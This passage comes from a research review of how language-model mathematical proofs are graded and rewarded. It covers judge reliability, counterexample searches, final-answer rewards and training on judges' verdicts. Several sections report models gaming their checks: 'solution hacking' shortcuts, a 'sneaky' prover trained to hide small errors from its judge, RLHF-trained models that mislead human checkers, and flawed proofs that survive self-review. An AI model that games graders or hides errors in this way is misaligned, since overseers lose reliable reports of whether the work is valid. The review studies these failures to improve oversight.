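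This strictness may come partly from how MABGrader breaks ties. On another solution, the arguments for marks of 5 and 7 both received the top rating. In the case study, MABGrader then takes the lower mark, which was correct here, but in the description of the method it breaks ties at random. When most judges are too generous, a rule that favours low marks helps regardless of the quality of the arguments.

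MABGrader makes 24 calls, eight to write the defences and 16 to rate them, where an ordinary judge makes one. In a test with the Qwen model, rating every defence five times took 48 calls in all and gave an agreement of 0.56. The bandit method achieved nearly the same agreement with half the calls. Rating each defence just once gave 0.40. Most of the improvement therefore comes from writing the defences and rating them repeatedly, and the bandit method mainly reduces the number of calls.

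Ospanov and colleagues point out that MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. That limits it to problems someone has already solved, which include many training problems but not open research problems.

### Searching for a counterexample

A judge can also ignore the proof and test the theorem. A single counterexample refutes it and is often quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, estimates that a claim such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2", with an explanation, takes a few minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five mistakes.

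MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, applied the idea to far more papers in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and searched for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, who took part in the study, gives these results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
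|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger writes that the study verified each counterexample and classified it by severity, but doesn't say whether people or a model did this. The figures should therefore be treated as the model's output, not as confirmed error rates. Most of the findings are recoverable, such as a theorem that fails in a trivial case its author forgot to exclude.

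The last row covers 39 of the earlier papers and two of the later ones. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had a major error, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about one in a hundred. The share of papers without any counterexample also rose sharply, so the fall in major errors is probably not due to chance.

Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Over a quarter of arXiv papers began to acknowledge AI use in the later period, and colleagues have told him that they check their drafts with AI. He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument.

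The later papers are more reliable if authors are fixing their errors, but they may be no better than before if the errors have become harder for a model to find, in which case the rate fell because the model missed more of them. The study's figures are consistent with both explanations. Counting the papers that acknowledge AI use doesn't show which is right either, since an author may have used AI to check the paper, to write it or both. To find out, experts would have to read a sample of the later papers in which the model found nothing, and compare the number of errors with that in a sample of earlier ones. Another possible explanation, which Gehrunger does not mention, is that GPT-6.1 Sol's training text included corrections to some of the older papers.

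A search for counterexamples can't expose a bad proof of a true statement, because a true statement has none. No map refutes the four-colour theorem, so the search would have found nothing wrong with Kempe's paper. In a more recent case, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol examined the proof of a 2023 theorem in one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers and found a mistake, which his co-author had also noticed, but reported that the theorem still seems to hold. A search for counterexamples to the theorem would have missed that mistake.

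A judge can also look for counterexamples to the claims inside a proof. Weber's fake proof about primes, for example, reaches a true theorem through a false claim, which the number 9 refutes. But a true claim has no counterexample even when the proof fails to justify it, so this search would probably not have exposed the gap in ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8.

Searching for counterexamples is even more limited in training, because developers normally ask models to prove statements that are known to be true. The search would find no counterexamples to those statements, and every invalid proof of them would pass this check.

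## Training on final answers

Rewarding only the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked, so the risk depends on how often a correct answer comes with an invalid argument. Several groups have measured this by grading both the answer and the argument.

### How often right answers come with invalid reasoning

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected only solutions that reached the right final answer to 112 competition problems. People who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or had nearly been selected for it, then judged the reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3 found the right answer about equally often. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent. The paper is not entirely clear about what these percentages are shares of, but on either reading about a third or more of o3's right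 answers had an invalid proof.

The gap is wider in Sheng, Lyu and colleagues' *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025). Their test has 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems, in which the model must find either the best possible constant or the relation between two expressions. One AI judge checks the answer. Four others look for logical gaps, miscalculations, improper rounding and conclusions drawn from a few examples. A solution must satisfy all five judges.

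| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution probably lowered some of the answer scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7 per cent of the answers right under this limit. The judges mostly agreed with human labels on trial solutions, but the judge for miscalculations was right only 71 per cent of the time. A rule that fails a solution for a single gap also counts recoverable errors as failures.

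Human markers found similar shares for two of these models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, who used 455 problems from olympiad shortlists. When the models reached the right answer, the whole solution was correct 12.5 per cent of the time for o1 and 14.3 per cent for o3-mini. Those percentages equal one in eight and one in seven, so they may rest on very few right answers.

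All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tested newer ones on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of three AI judges classified the solutions:

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers classed as hacked |
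|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

A hacked solution can still be valid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is correct.

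Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but this is uncertain. On solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39 per cent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. At those rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if more than about 30 per cent of solutions were hacked. If 10 per cent were, it would flag about 21 per cent. The low figure for Gemini is also partly due to the voting rule. Gemini is one of the three judges and may not judge its own solutions, so a Gemini solution counts as hacked only if both other judges agree.

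The studies' standards differ too much to show how fast the gap is closing. But in all of them, a final-answer reward would have given full credit to many solutions that the markers rejected, and the number of these varied greatly between models with similar answer scores.

### Two early training experiments

Tests of finished models can't isolate the effect of the final-answer reward, because developers combine it with other data and rewards. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on grade-school word problems.

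In the final-answer version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and was then trained to imitate those with the right answer. The researchers repeated this for several rounds and picked the best round. Another version was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Other versions used a reward model that scored each step. One kind of reward model learned from final answers alone, by predicting after each step whether the solution would reach the right answer. The other kind learned from human labels of whether the steps so far were correct.

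To measure reasoning errors, human raters read 200 solutions with right answers from each version and noted whether any step was wrong. At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions and chose one, by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model:

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
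| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers | Reward model (final answers) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a reward model (final answers) | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a reward model (human labels) | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers made more reasoning errors. Adding final-answer training to the imitation of human solutions improved the answers slightly and left the reasoning about the same. But the error rates are noisy. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if errors counted only when both raters found one, and 31.7 per cent if one rater was enough. The raters did not mark the model before training, so the experiment can't show whether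 final-answer training improved its reasoning.

The reward model in the fifth row was trained only on final answers, but surprisingly, its scores matched the human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels. A likely reason is that a wrong step in a grade-school calculation usually spoils the answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to these problems. On problems where a bad method often gives the right answer, a reward model trained this way would learn to score that method highly.

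Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a similar comparison on MATH, a collection of harder problems. They released 800,000 human labels for individual steps, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues collected. They report that step-level supervision clearly outperformed final-answer supervision and their best model solved 78 per cent of a representative sample of the test problems.

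The two studies therefore disagree about final answers, where Uesato and colleagues found little difference. The harder problems or the larger number of labels could explain this, but both changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The 78 per cent is the share of problems solved, so it doesn't measure how often right answers come from faulty reasoning, which Uesato and colleagues were interested in.

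### The argument that final-answer rewards favour sound reasoning

Labels for individual steps are expensive, and most later work did not use them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that recent studies of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards almost exclusively reward the final answer. Researchers disagree about whether this improves models' reasoning.

The dispute began with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models caught up when K was large enough. They concluded that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Wen, Liu and colleagues object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that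 a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

Their own argument starts from an inequality. Let α be the probability that an attempt with sound reasoning gets the right answer, and β the same probability for an attempt with unsound reasoning. They assume that

α > β.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. Thirty are sound, and 27 of those get the right answer. Of the 70 unsound attempts, 33 do. Then α is 0.90, β is 0.47 and the average reward is 0.60. Under GRPO, sound attempts then have an average advantage of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.26. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely, although more than half of the right answers came from unsound reasoning. In general, if p is the share of sound attempts and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

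(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound attempts and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound ones.

The final-answer check is therefore a crude test of reasoning, with an acceptance rate of α (90 per cent in the example) and a rejection rate of 1 − β (53 per cent).

To test this, Wen and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it has both a right answer and sound reasoning. They call the probability of at least one such success in K attempts CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on final answers, on two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The original model caught up on the usual measure as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier collections, and it had none on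 a third that contains many physics problems.

They also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. But after 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, while a substantial share of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. The reward can do little to correct those flaws, since GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward.

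### Objections and later tests

The results depend on the judge that marked the reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Dekoninck and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model on 292 proofs that people had marked, and it judged 70.7 per cent of them correctly. Only 36 per cent of those proofs were valid, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64 per cent.

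Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model still scored well when a solution counted only if the judge accepted it every time. But a judge tends to make the same mistakes each time it reads a solution. If training also made solutions look tidier, the judge might have missed more errors in them than in the untrained model's solutions, which would exaggerate the improvement. Human graders could settle this by marking solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

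A second difficulty is that the inequality applies to anything that tends to accompany right answers. Wen and colleagues substitute "long" and "short" for sound and unsound to explain why solutions get longer during training. They also acknowledge that α may not exceed β on some problems, where training could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies a simplified setting in which reasoning is a sequence of choices. Training on final answers provably finds the correct sequence if correct choices lead to right answers sufficiently more often than incorrect ones. If the model is poor at the start of training, later mistakes may keep correct choices from leading to right answers often enough, and training can settle on a wrong method.

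In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on final answers for 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at successive points and checked how likely the model was to give the same answer. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model. If that model reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

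Training generally raised accuracy, but the influence of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference on 18 tasks. In one matrix task, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. But both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

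Neither measure tests validity, since a model can write a valid derivation after it has settled on an answer. The experiment also used a small model and mostly tasks unlike proofs, so it doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' findings on AIME. But it suggests that their assumption may fail when the answer no longer depends on the text, because sound and unsound texts may then lead to right answers about equally often. If so, α and β are nearly equal, and the reward does little to favour sound text. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: training briefly on good examples of reasoning beforehand, and adding their two measures to the reward.

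In Ren and colleagues' comparison of successive models, the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 37.0 per cent with GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4 per cent with Opus 4.7, but rose to 35.2 per cent with Opus 4.8. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of final-answer rewards from that of other changes in training.

### Guessing from small cases

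β is an average over every kind of unsound reasoning, including methods that nearly always work. For example, the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16. Someone who spots the pattern and answers that the first n odd numbers sum to n² is right without having proved it.

Guessing a pattern from small cases can also fail. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions inside is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31, not 32, for six. A final-answer reward penalises such guesses only when the pattern breaks, so in a collection where most patterns continue, it usually rewards them.

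Suppose the 70 unsound attempts in the earlier example consist of 45 careless ones and 25 guesses from small cases:

| Reasoning | Attempts | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30 | 27 | +0.61 |
| Careless | 45 | 9 | −0.82 |
| Guess from small cases | 25 | 24 | +0.73 |

α still exceeds β, and unsound attempts as a whole still have a negative average advantage. But the guesses get more credit than the sound attempts do, because a long derivation offers more chances for a slip. Once training has eliminated the careless attempts, β rises to 0.96 and the inequality reverses. This is the same problem as a judge that catches visible flaws and misses hidden ones.

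Across the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, about 60 per cent of solutions guessed by generalising from examples, for instance by claiming an inequality for all positive numbers because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. Even without looking at any examples, a model that always chose the most common relation would be right on 26 per cent of their problems with six possible relations.

The form of the answer may also affect how often hacked solutions occur. Ren and colleagues found them in 16 per cent of attempts on one set of physics problems and in 42 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems. They suspect that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, but haven't shown that this causes the difference. The training problems for DAPO-Qwen-32B all had whole-number answers.

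Ren and colleagues also instructed three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the instruction, right answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and admissions of failure rose from zero to 22.5 per cent. Right answers without a shortcut fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent, so much of the lost score had come from shortcuts, though the instruction also suppressed some legitimate solutions.

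### When the problem is to prove a given statement

A pure proof problem states the conclusion in advance. A model asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes can end every attempt with "therefore there are infinitely many primes". A program that checks only the ending accepts them all, so α and β both equal 1 and the inequality fails. The model learns nothing because every attempt gets the same reward.

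Developers can sometimes turn a proof problem into a question with a final answer, as Sheng and colleagues did for their training problems. For example, "Prove that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b" becomes "Find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b". Setting a and b to 1 shows that C can't be more than 2. A model can then answer 2 and get the full reward without proving that the inequality holds for all positive a and b, as the original problem required.

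Training on problems with answers might still improve a model's proofs indirectly. In 2025, Guo and colleagues tested models on their 200 proof problems, using an AI judge whose verdicts they compared with human ones on a sample. The January version of DeepSeek-R1 proved 14 per cent, the May version 37 per cent and o3 32.5 per cent. These models could write some valid proofs, but the test doesn't show which part of their training gave them that ability. The theorem by Wen and colleagues covers only the problems used in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to others.

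Some developers now use final-answer rewards only in the first stage of training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes first using these rewards to teach a model to search for solutions, then switching to a judge's score for the whole proof. The paper's reason for the switch is that many olympiad solutions reach the right answer despite hidden gaps, unjustified steps or missing cases.

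## Training on a judge's verdict

A judge that marks the whole proof can penalise a gap even when the final answer is correct, but it also rewards flawed proofs when it misses the flaws. Researchers have to measure correctness separately from the judge's approval to tell whether training on its verdicts improves the work or only hides the flaws better. The clearest training experiments of this kind used tasks whose answers a program can check, not proofs.

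### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school-level arithmetic problems. In one version of their experiment, a judge learned to predict whether a solution was correct, and the prover's only reward was the judge's score. They trained the prover until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were right, added its solutions to the judge's training examples, trained a new judge and started again. In later rounds the prover generally needed more training to reach that point, so the judges became harder to fool. Human checkers got no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones over the rounds, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

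The main version gives the prover two roles. In the helpful role it has to write correct solutions that convince the judge, and in the sneaky role it has to write incorrect ones that convince the judge. The reward compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that is no better than average gets −1. One that is above average gains the difference if its answer suits the role and loses the same amount if it does not. For four solutions with an average score of 1, the rewards would be:

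| Solution | Judge's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, convincing | 3 | −2 | +2 |
| Right answer, convincing | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Right answer, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The judge gives its highest score to the wrong solution in the first row, so a reward based on that score alone would encourage it. Here the reward also depends on the known answer, so the helpful prover gets a negative reward for that solution. The sneaky prover learns to write such solutions, which then become training examples for the next judge. Each new judge starts from the same original model and is trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.

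In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's work. By the end, the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were just as easy to check. Training on final answers alone gave the most correct answers, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people checked them more slowly and less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy, compared with training on answers alone, a "legibility tax".

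The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones often had a single small one. In one late example, two friends split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, so each friend pays $100 instead of $75. In the pilot study, people became less accurate at checking these solutions over the rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

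A different reward worked less well. It gave the same low reward to every solution whose answer did not suit the prover's role, however convincing the solution was. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the two roles quickly developed different styles, so a judge could recognise the sneaky prover without looking for errors. To test how different the styles were, they trained a very small model to tell the two roles apart. With this reward, the task stayed easy throughout. With the main reward, it was easy in the first round, but by the last round the small model did little better than chance.

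The method relies on known answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to problems that ask for a proof. Someone would first have to find out another way which convincing proofs are invalid. A solution also counts as correct in the experiment if its answer is right, so the results do not show that the helpful prover's steps were valid.

### When people give the approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects human readers. (They are not the Wen and colleagues who studied final-answer rewards.) The language models wrote programs and answered questions about long passages. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained to predict human judgements, either of answers to such questions or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests in the collection, because a pilot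 study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Readers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Their approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs rejected, before | Wrong outputs rejected, after |
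|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed doesn't explain the fall in the rejection rate. The readers also put in at least as much effort on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

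The programs show how training against a partial check can teach a model to make errors that the check misses. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a reader wrote. After training, some passed all of a reader's three to five tests but failed others. The programs also became harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so readers had to rely on testing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

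The question-answering results are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward model never saw the passage that a question was about, while the model in training saw only the beginning of it. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of these extracts did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model could therefore score only the argument, and the model in training could learn little except how to argue persuasively.

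Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer base model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned almost nothing, yet the reward hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the original model failed to learn the task, but it may not be the only reason the reward rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the study with human readers or retrain the programming model, although about 30 per cent of the programming problems were also cut short.

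Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they think the original study's set-up inflated the effect. Their result is the better guide for ordinary questions with the text at hand. A prover attempting a theorem beyond its ability is closer to the original set-up, because it can't find a valid proof and its judge may be unable to check the decisive step. Neither study tested this case, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how often a prover misleads its judge.

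### A flawed proof that survives every revision

A proof can also come to satisfy a judge without any training. Many systems for hard problems have a solver write a proof and a judge, often the same model, list its faults. The solver then revises the proof until the judge finds none. This process leaves in place any faults the judge can't detect. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) say in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that such a system has fallen into a "cognitive well" when it settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the judge consider basically correct.

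An earlier study tested a system by Huang and Yang on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, the system produced a proof that its own judge gave full marks five times in a row, but most of those proofs were completely wrong. Expert graders gave the system 24 per cent of the available marks. When Dang and colleagues ran the same system, it accepted 15 proofs, and an automatic marker with a reference solution gave 14 of them full marks. They warn that this marker does not reveal all the false acceptances that the earlier study found.

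The fifteenth proof includes an admission that it is not a complete solution and establishes only two partial results. Dang and colleagues ran the judge on it 20 more times, and the judge accepted it six times. When they removed the admission, the judge rejected the proof all 20 times. According to them, the admission led the judge to check whether the partial results were true and disregard the original problem. At a rate of 6 in 20, the judge would accept the proof five times in a row only about once in 400 tries. But the system can make up to 30 revisions in each of up to 100 runs, which gives unlikely acceptances many chances to occur.

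*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) used a similar loop between two copies of GPT-5. Le Duc and Liberti reported solving five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But the November 2025 version opens with a warning not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because the human and formal checks were still in progress.

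### Taking a claim out of its proof

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy that starts when revision stalls. A model picks out the claims on which the unfinished proofs depend and writes each one as a separate problem, together with its negation. New copies of the solver, which do not see the original proof, then try to prove both versions. If one succeeds, the result goes into a shared list for the next round of attempts. One solver in each round starts without the list, in case the earlier ideas were all misguided.

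Weber's fake proof about primes shows how this could help. Its false step looks like a standard fact in the middle of a familiar argument, but a solver asked to prove the step's negation only has to find the counterexample 9.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55 per cent on the 30 problems. Without the separate claims, it scored 34.3 per cent, even with as many tokens for every problem as the full system needed for its hardest one. More attempts alone therefore don't explain the improvement. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6 per cent at about $9 per problem.

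The 87.6 per cent comes from the automatic marker, which can be too generous. However, experts who had not seen the automatic marks gave similar marks to one complete run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro. This is some of the best evidence in this area of proofs improving under independent marking, although the system changes how the models work together and does not train them. Research problems may be much harder for it. A Princeton system also called Momus, like that of Dang and colleagues, passed only one problem in First Proof's second batch, in a run affected by technical faults.

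The evidence for why the remedy works is weaker. Dang and colleagues believe that a flawed proof distorts the model's judgement of the claims within it. To test this, they had the system try to settle 73 claims, first in isolation and then with the original problem and two earlier attempts in view. It settled 30 in isolation and 25 with the extra text. They emphasise that it failed to settle 20 of those 30 the second time. But the totals imply that it also settled 15 of the other 43 with the extra text. So the system settled about a third of the claims with the extra text, whether or not it had settled them in isolation, which suggests that much of the difference was chance. Of the 35 claims it settled only once, 20 were in isolation and 15 were with the extra text, and a coin tossed 35 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time.

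Their comparison of judges bears directly on the choice of a reward. One judge reads only the problem and the proof, and the other also sees three earlier attempts at the problem. Counting a mark of 6 or 7 out of 7 as acceptance, their results on 1,000 proofs with human marks are:

| Judge | Marks in the same band as the human marks | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without earlier attempts | 28.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
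| With earlier attempts | 49.8% | 91.2% | 73.1% |

The second judge agrees with people much more often, but Dang and colleagues found that the first works better inside their system. When a judge wrongly rejects a valid proof, the solver tries again and may even improve it, whereas wrongly accepting an invalid proof ends the search. Strictness does more harm in training, because a valid proof that the judge rejects loses its reward. Even so, the comparison shows that the judge that agrees most often with people is not always the best one to optimise against.

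### Rewarding an honest assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialist mathematics model from November 2025, scored 61.9 per cent on the same 30 problems. According to Dang and colleagues, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each, then refines the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. That allows more than 65,000 calls to the model per problem, at an estimated cost of over $3,000. The score reflects both the model's training and this search, so it doesn't measure how much the training alone contributed.

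The subtitle of the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper is *Towards self-verifiable mathematical reasoning*. One way to pursue that aim is to reward a prover for assessing its own work correctly. As an illustration, let three quarters of the reward depend on whether the judge accepts the proof, and one quarter on whether the prover's own verdict matches the judge's. The average reward for a flawed proof is then:

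| Chance that the judge accepts the flawed proof | Prover calls it valid | Prover admits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.27 | 0.385 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.675 |

Admitting the flaw earns a higher reward in the first row and a lower one in the second. The two options earn the same reward when the judge accepts the proof half the time. As with a penalty for wrong answers, bluffing still earns more for the best-hidden flaws. The calculation also assumes that admitting a flaw doesn't affect the judge's verdict, but an admission made the unfinished olympiad proof more acceptable.

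### Training the judge on its reasons

If developers train a judge by rewarding each correct verdict, they also reward it for rejecting flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues therefore rewarded their judge with a score that takes its reasons into account, similar to the one they use in VerifierBench.

Consider eight readings of one flawed proof. Two reject it for the right reason, four reject it for a wrong reason and two accept it. On the VerifierBench scale, these readings can earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points respectively. After normalisation within the group, the two rewards have different effects:

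| Reading | Advantage, verdict only | Advantage, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects for the right reason | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Rejects for a wrong reason | +0.58 | 0 |
| Accepts | −1.73 | −1.41 |

If the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, training reinforces invented objections to a proof as strongly as the real one. Scoring the judge's reasons as well limits the reinforcement to the real objection.

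This reward needs expert notes, so Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 annotated proofs. They had chosen difficult cases, most of which contained errors, and a judge trained on such a collection learns to reject proofs too often. To balance the collection, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions. They kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted, and added them as valid examples.

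These are the results on the 94 proofs they had kept out of the training. Each row adds one change to the row before, except that the reward for reasons replaces the reward for the verdict alone:

| Version of the judge | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
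| More expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight readings with a veto | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The reward for reasons improved the harmonic mean by 2.6 points. If half of the 94 proofs are invalid, the higher rejection rate means two or three more flawed proofs were caught, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. The repaired proofs had a much larger effect, raising the acceptance rate by almost 25 points while lowering the rejection rate by less than three.

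Besides providing balance, the repaired proofs may help because each one probably shares most of its wording with the flawed version, so a judge can't tell the two apart by style and has to look at the passage that changed. Kong and colleagues did not test this explanation. They relied on models to confirm the repairs, and if those models missed a flaw, the new judge learned to accept it as part of a valid proof.

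GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 70.6 on the same 94 proofs. The fairest comparison is probably with the trained judge's 79.1, because the 82.1 used eight readings. Even with the veto, the trained judge would accept many invalid proofs on hard problems. If one attempt in twenty is valid, about 22 per cent of the proofs it accepts would be valid, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.5-xhigh at its rates on this set.

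These figures measure agreement with experts. Kong and colleagues use the judge to mark other models' proofs and do not report training a prover on its verdicts. None of the 94 proofs came from a model that had learned what this judge overlooks, so the rejection rate could fall once a prover is trained on its verdicts. To find out whether such training would improve the proofs, researchers would have to train one copy of a prover with this judge and another with an ordinary judge, then have experts mark both sets without knowing which judge supplied the reward.

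## Machine-checked proofs as a reward and their limits

If a prover writes its proofs in Lean, a program can check every inference, so no judge has to read them. The remaining problem is whether the Lean text matches the mathematics people wanted proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof term, an object that has to fit the statement. The first line here is Hilbert's rule for combining A with "A implies B", and the second is a failed attempt to run the rule backwards:

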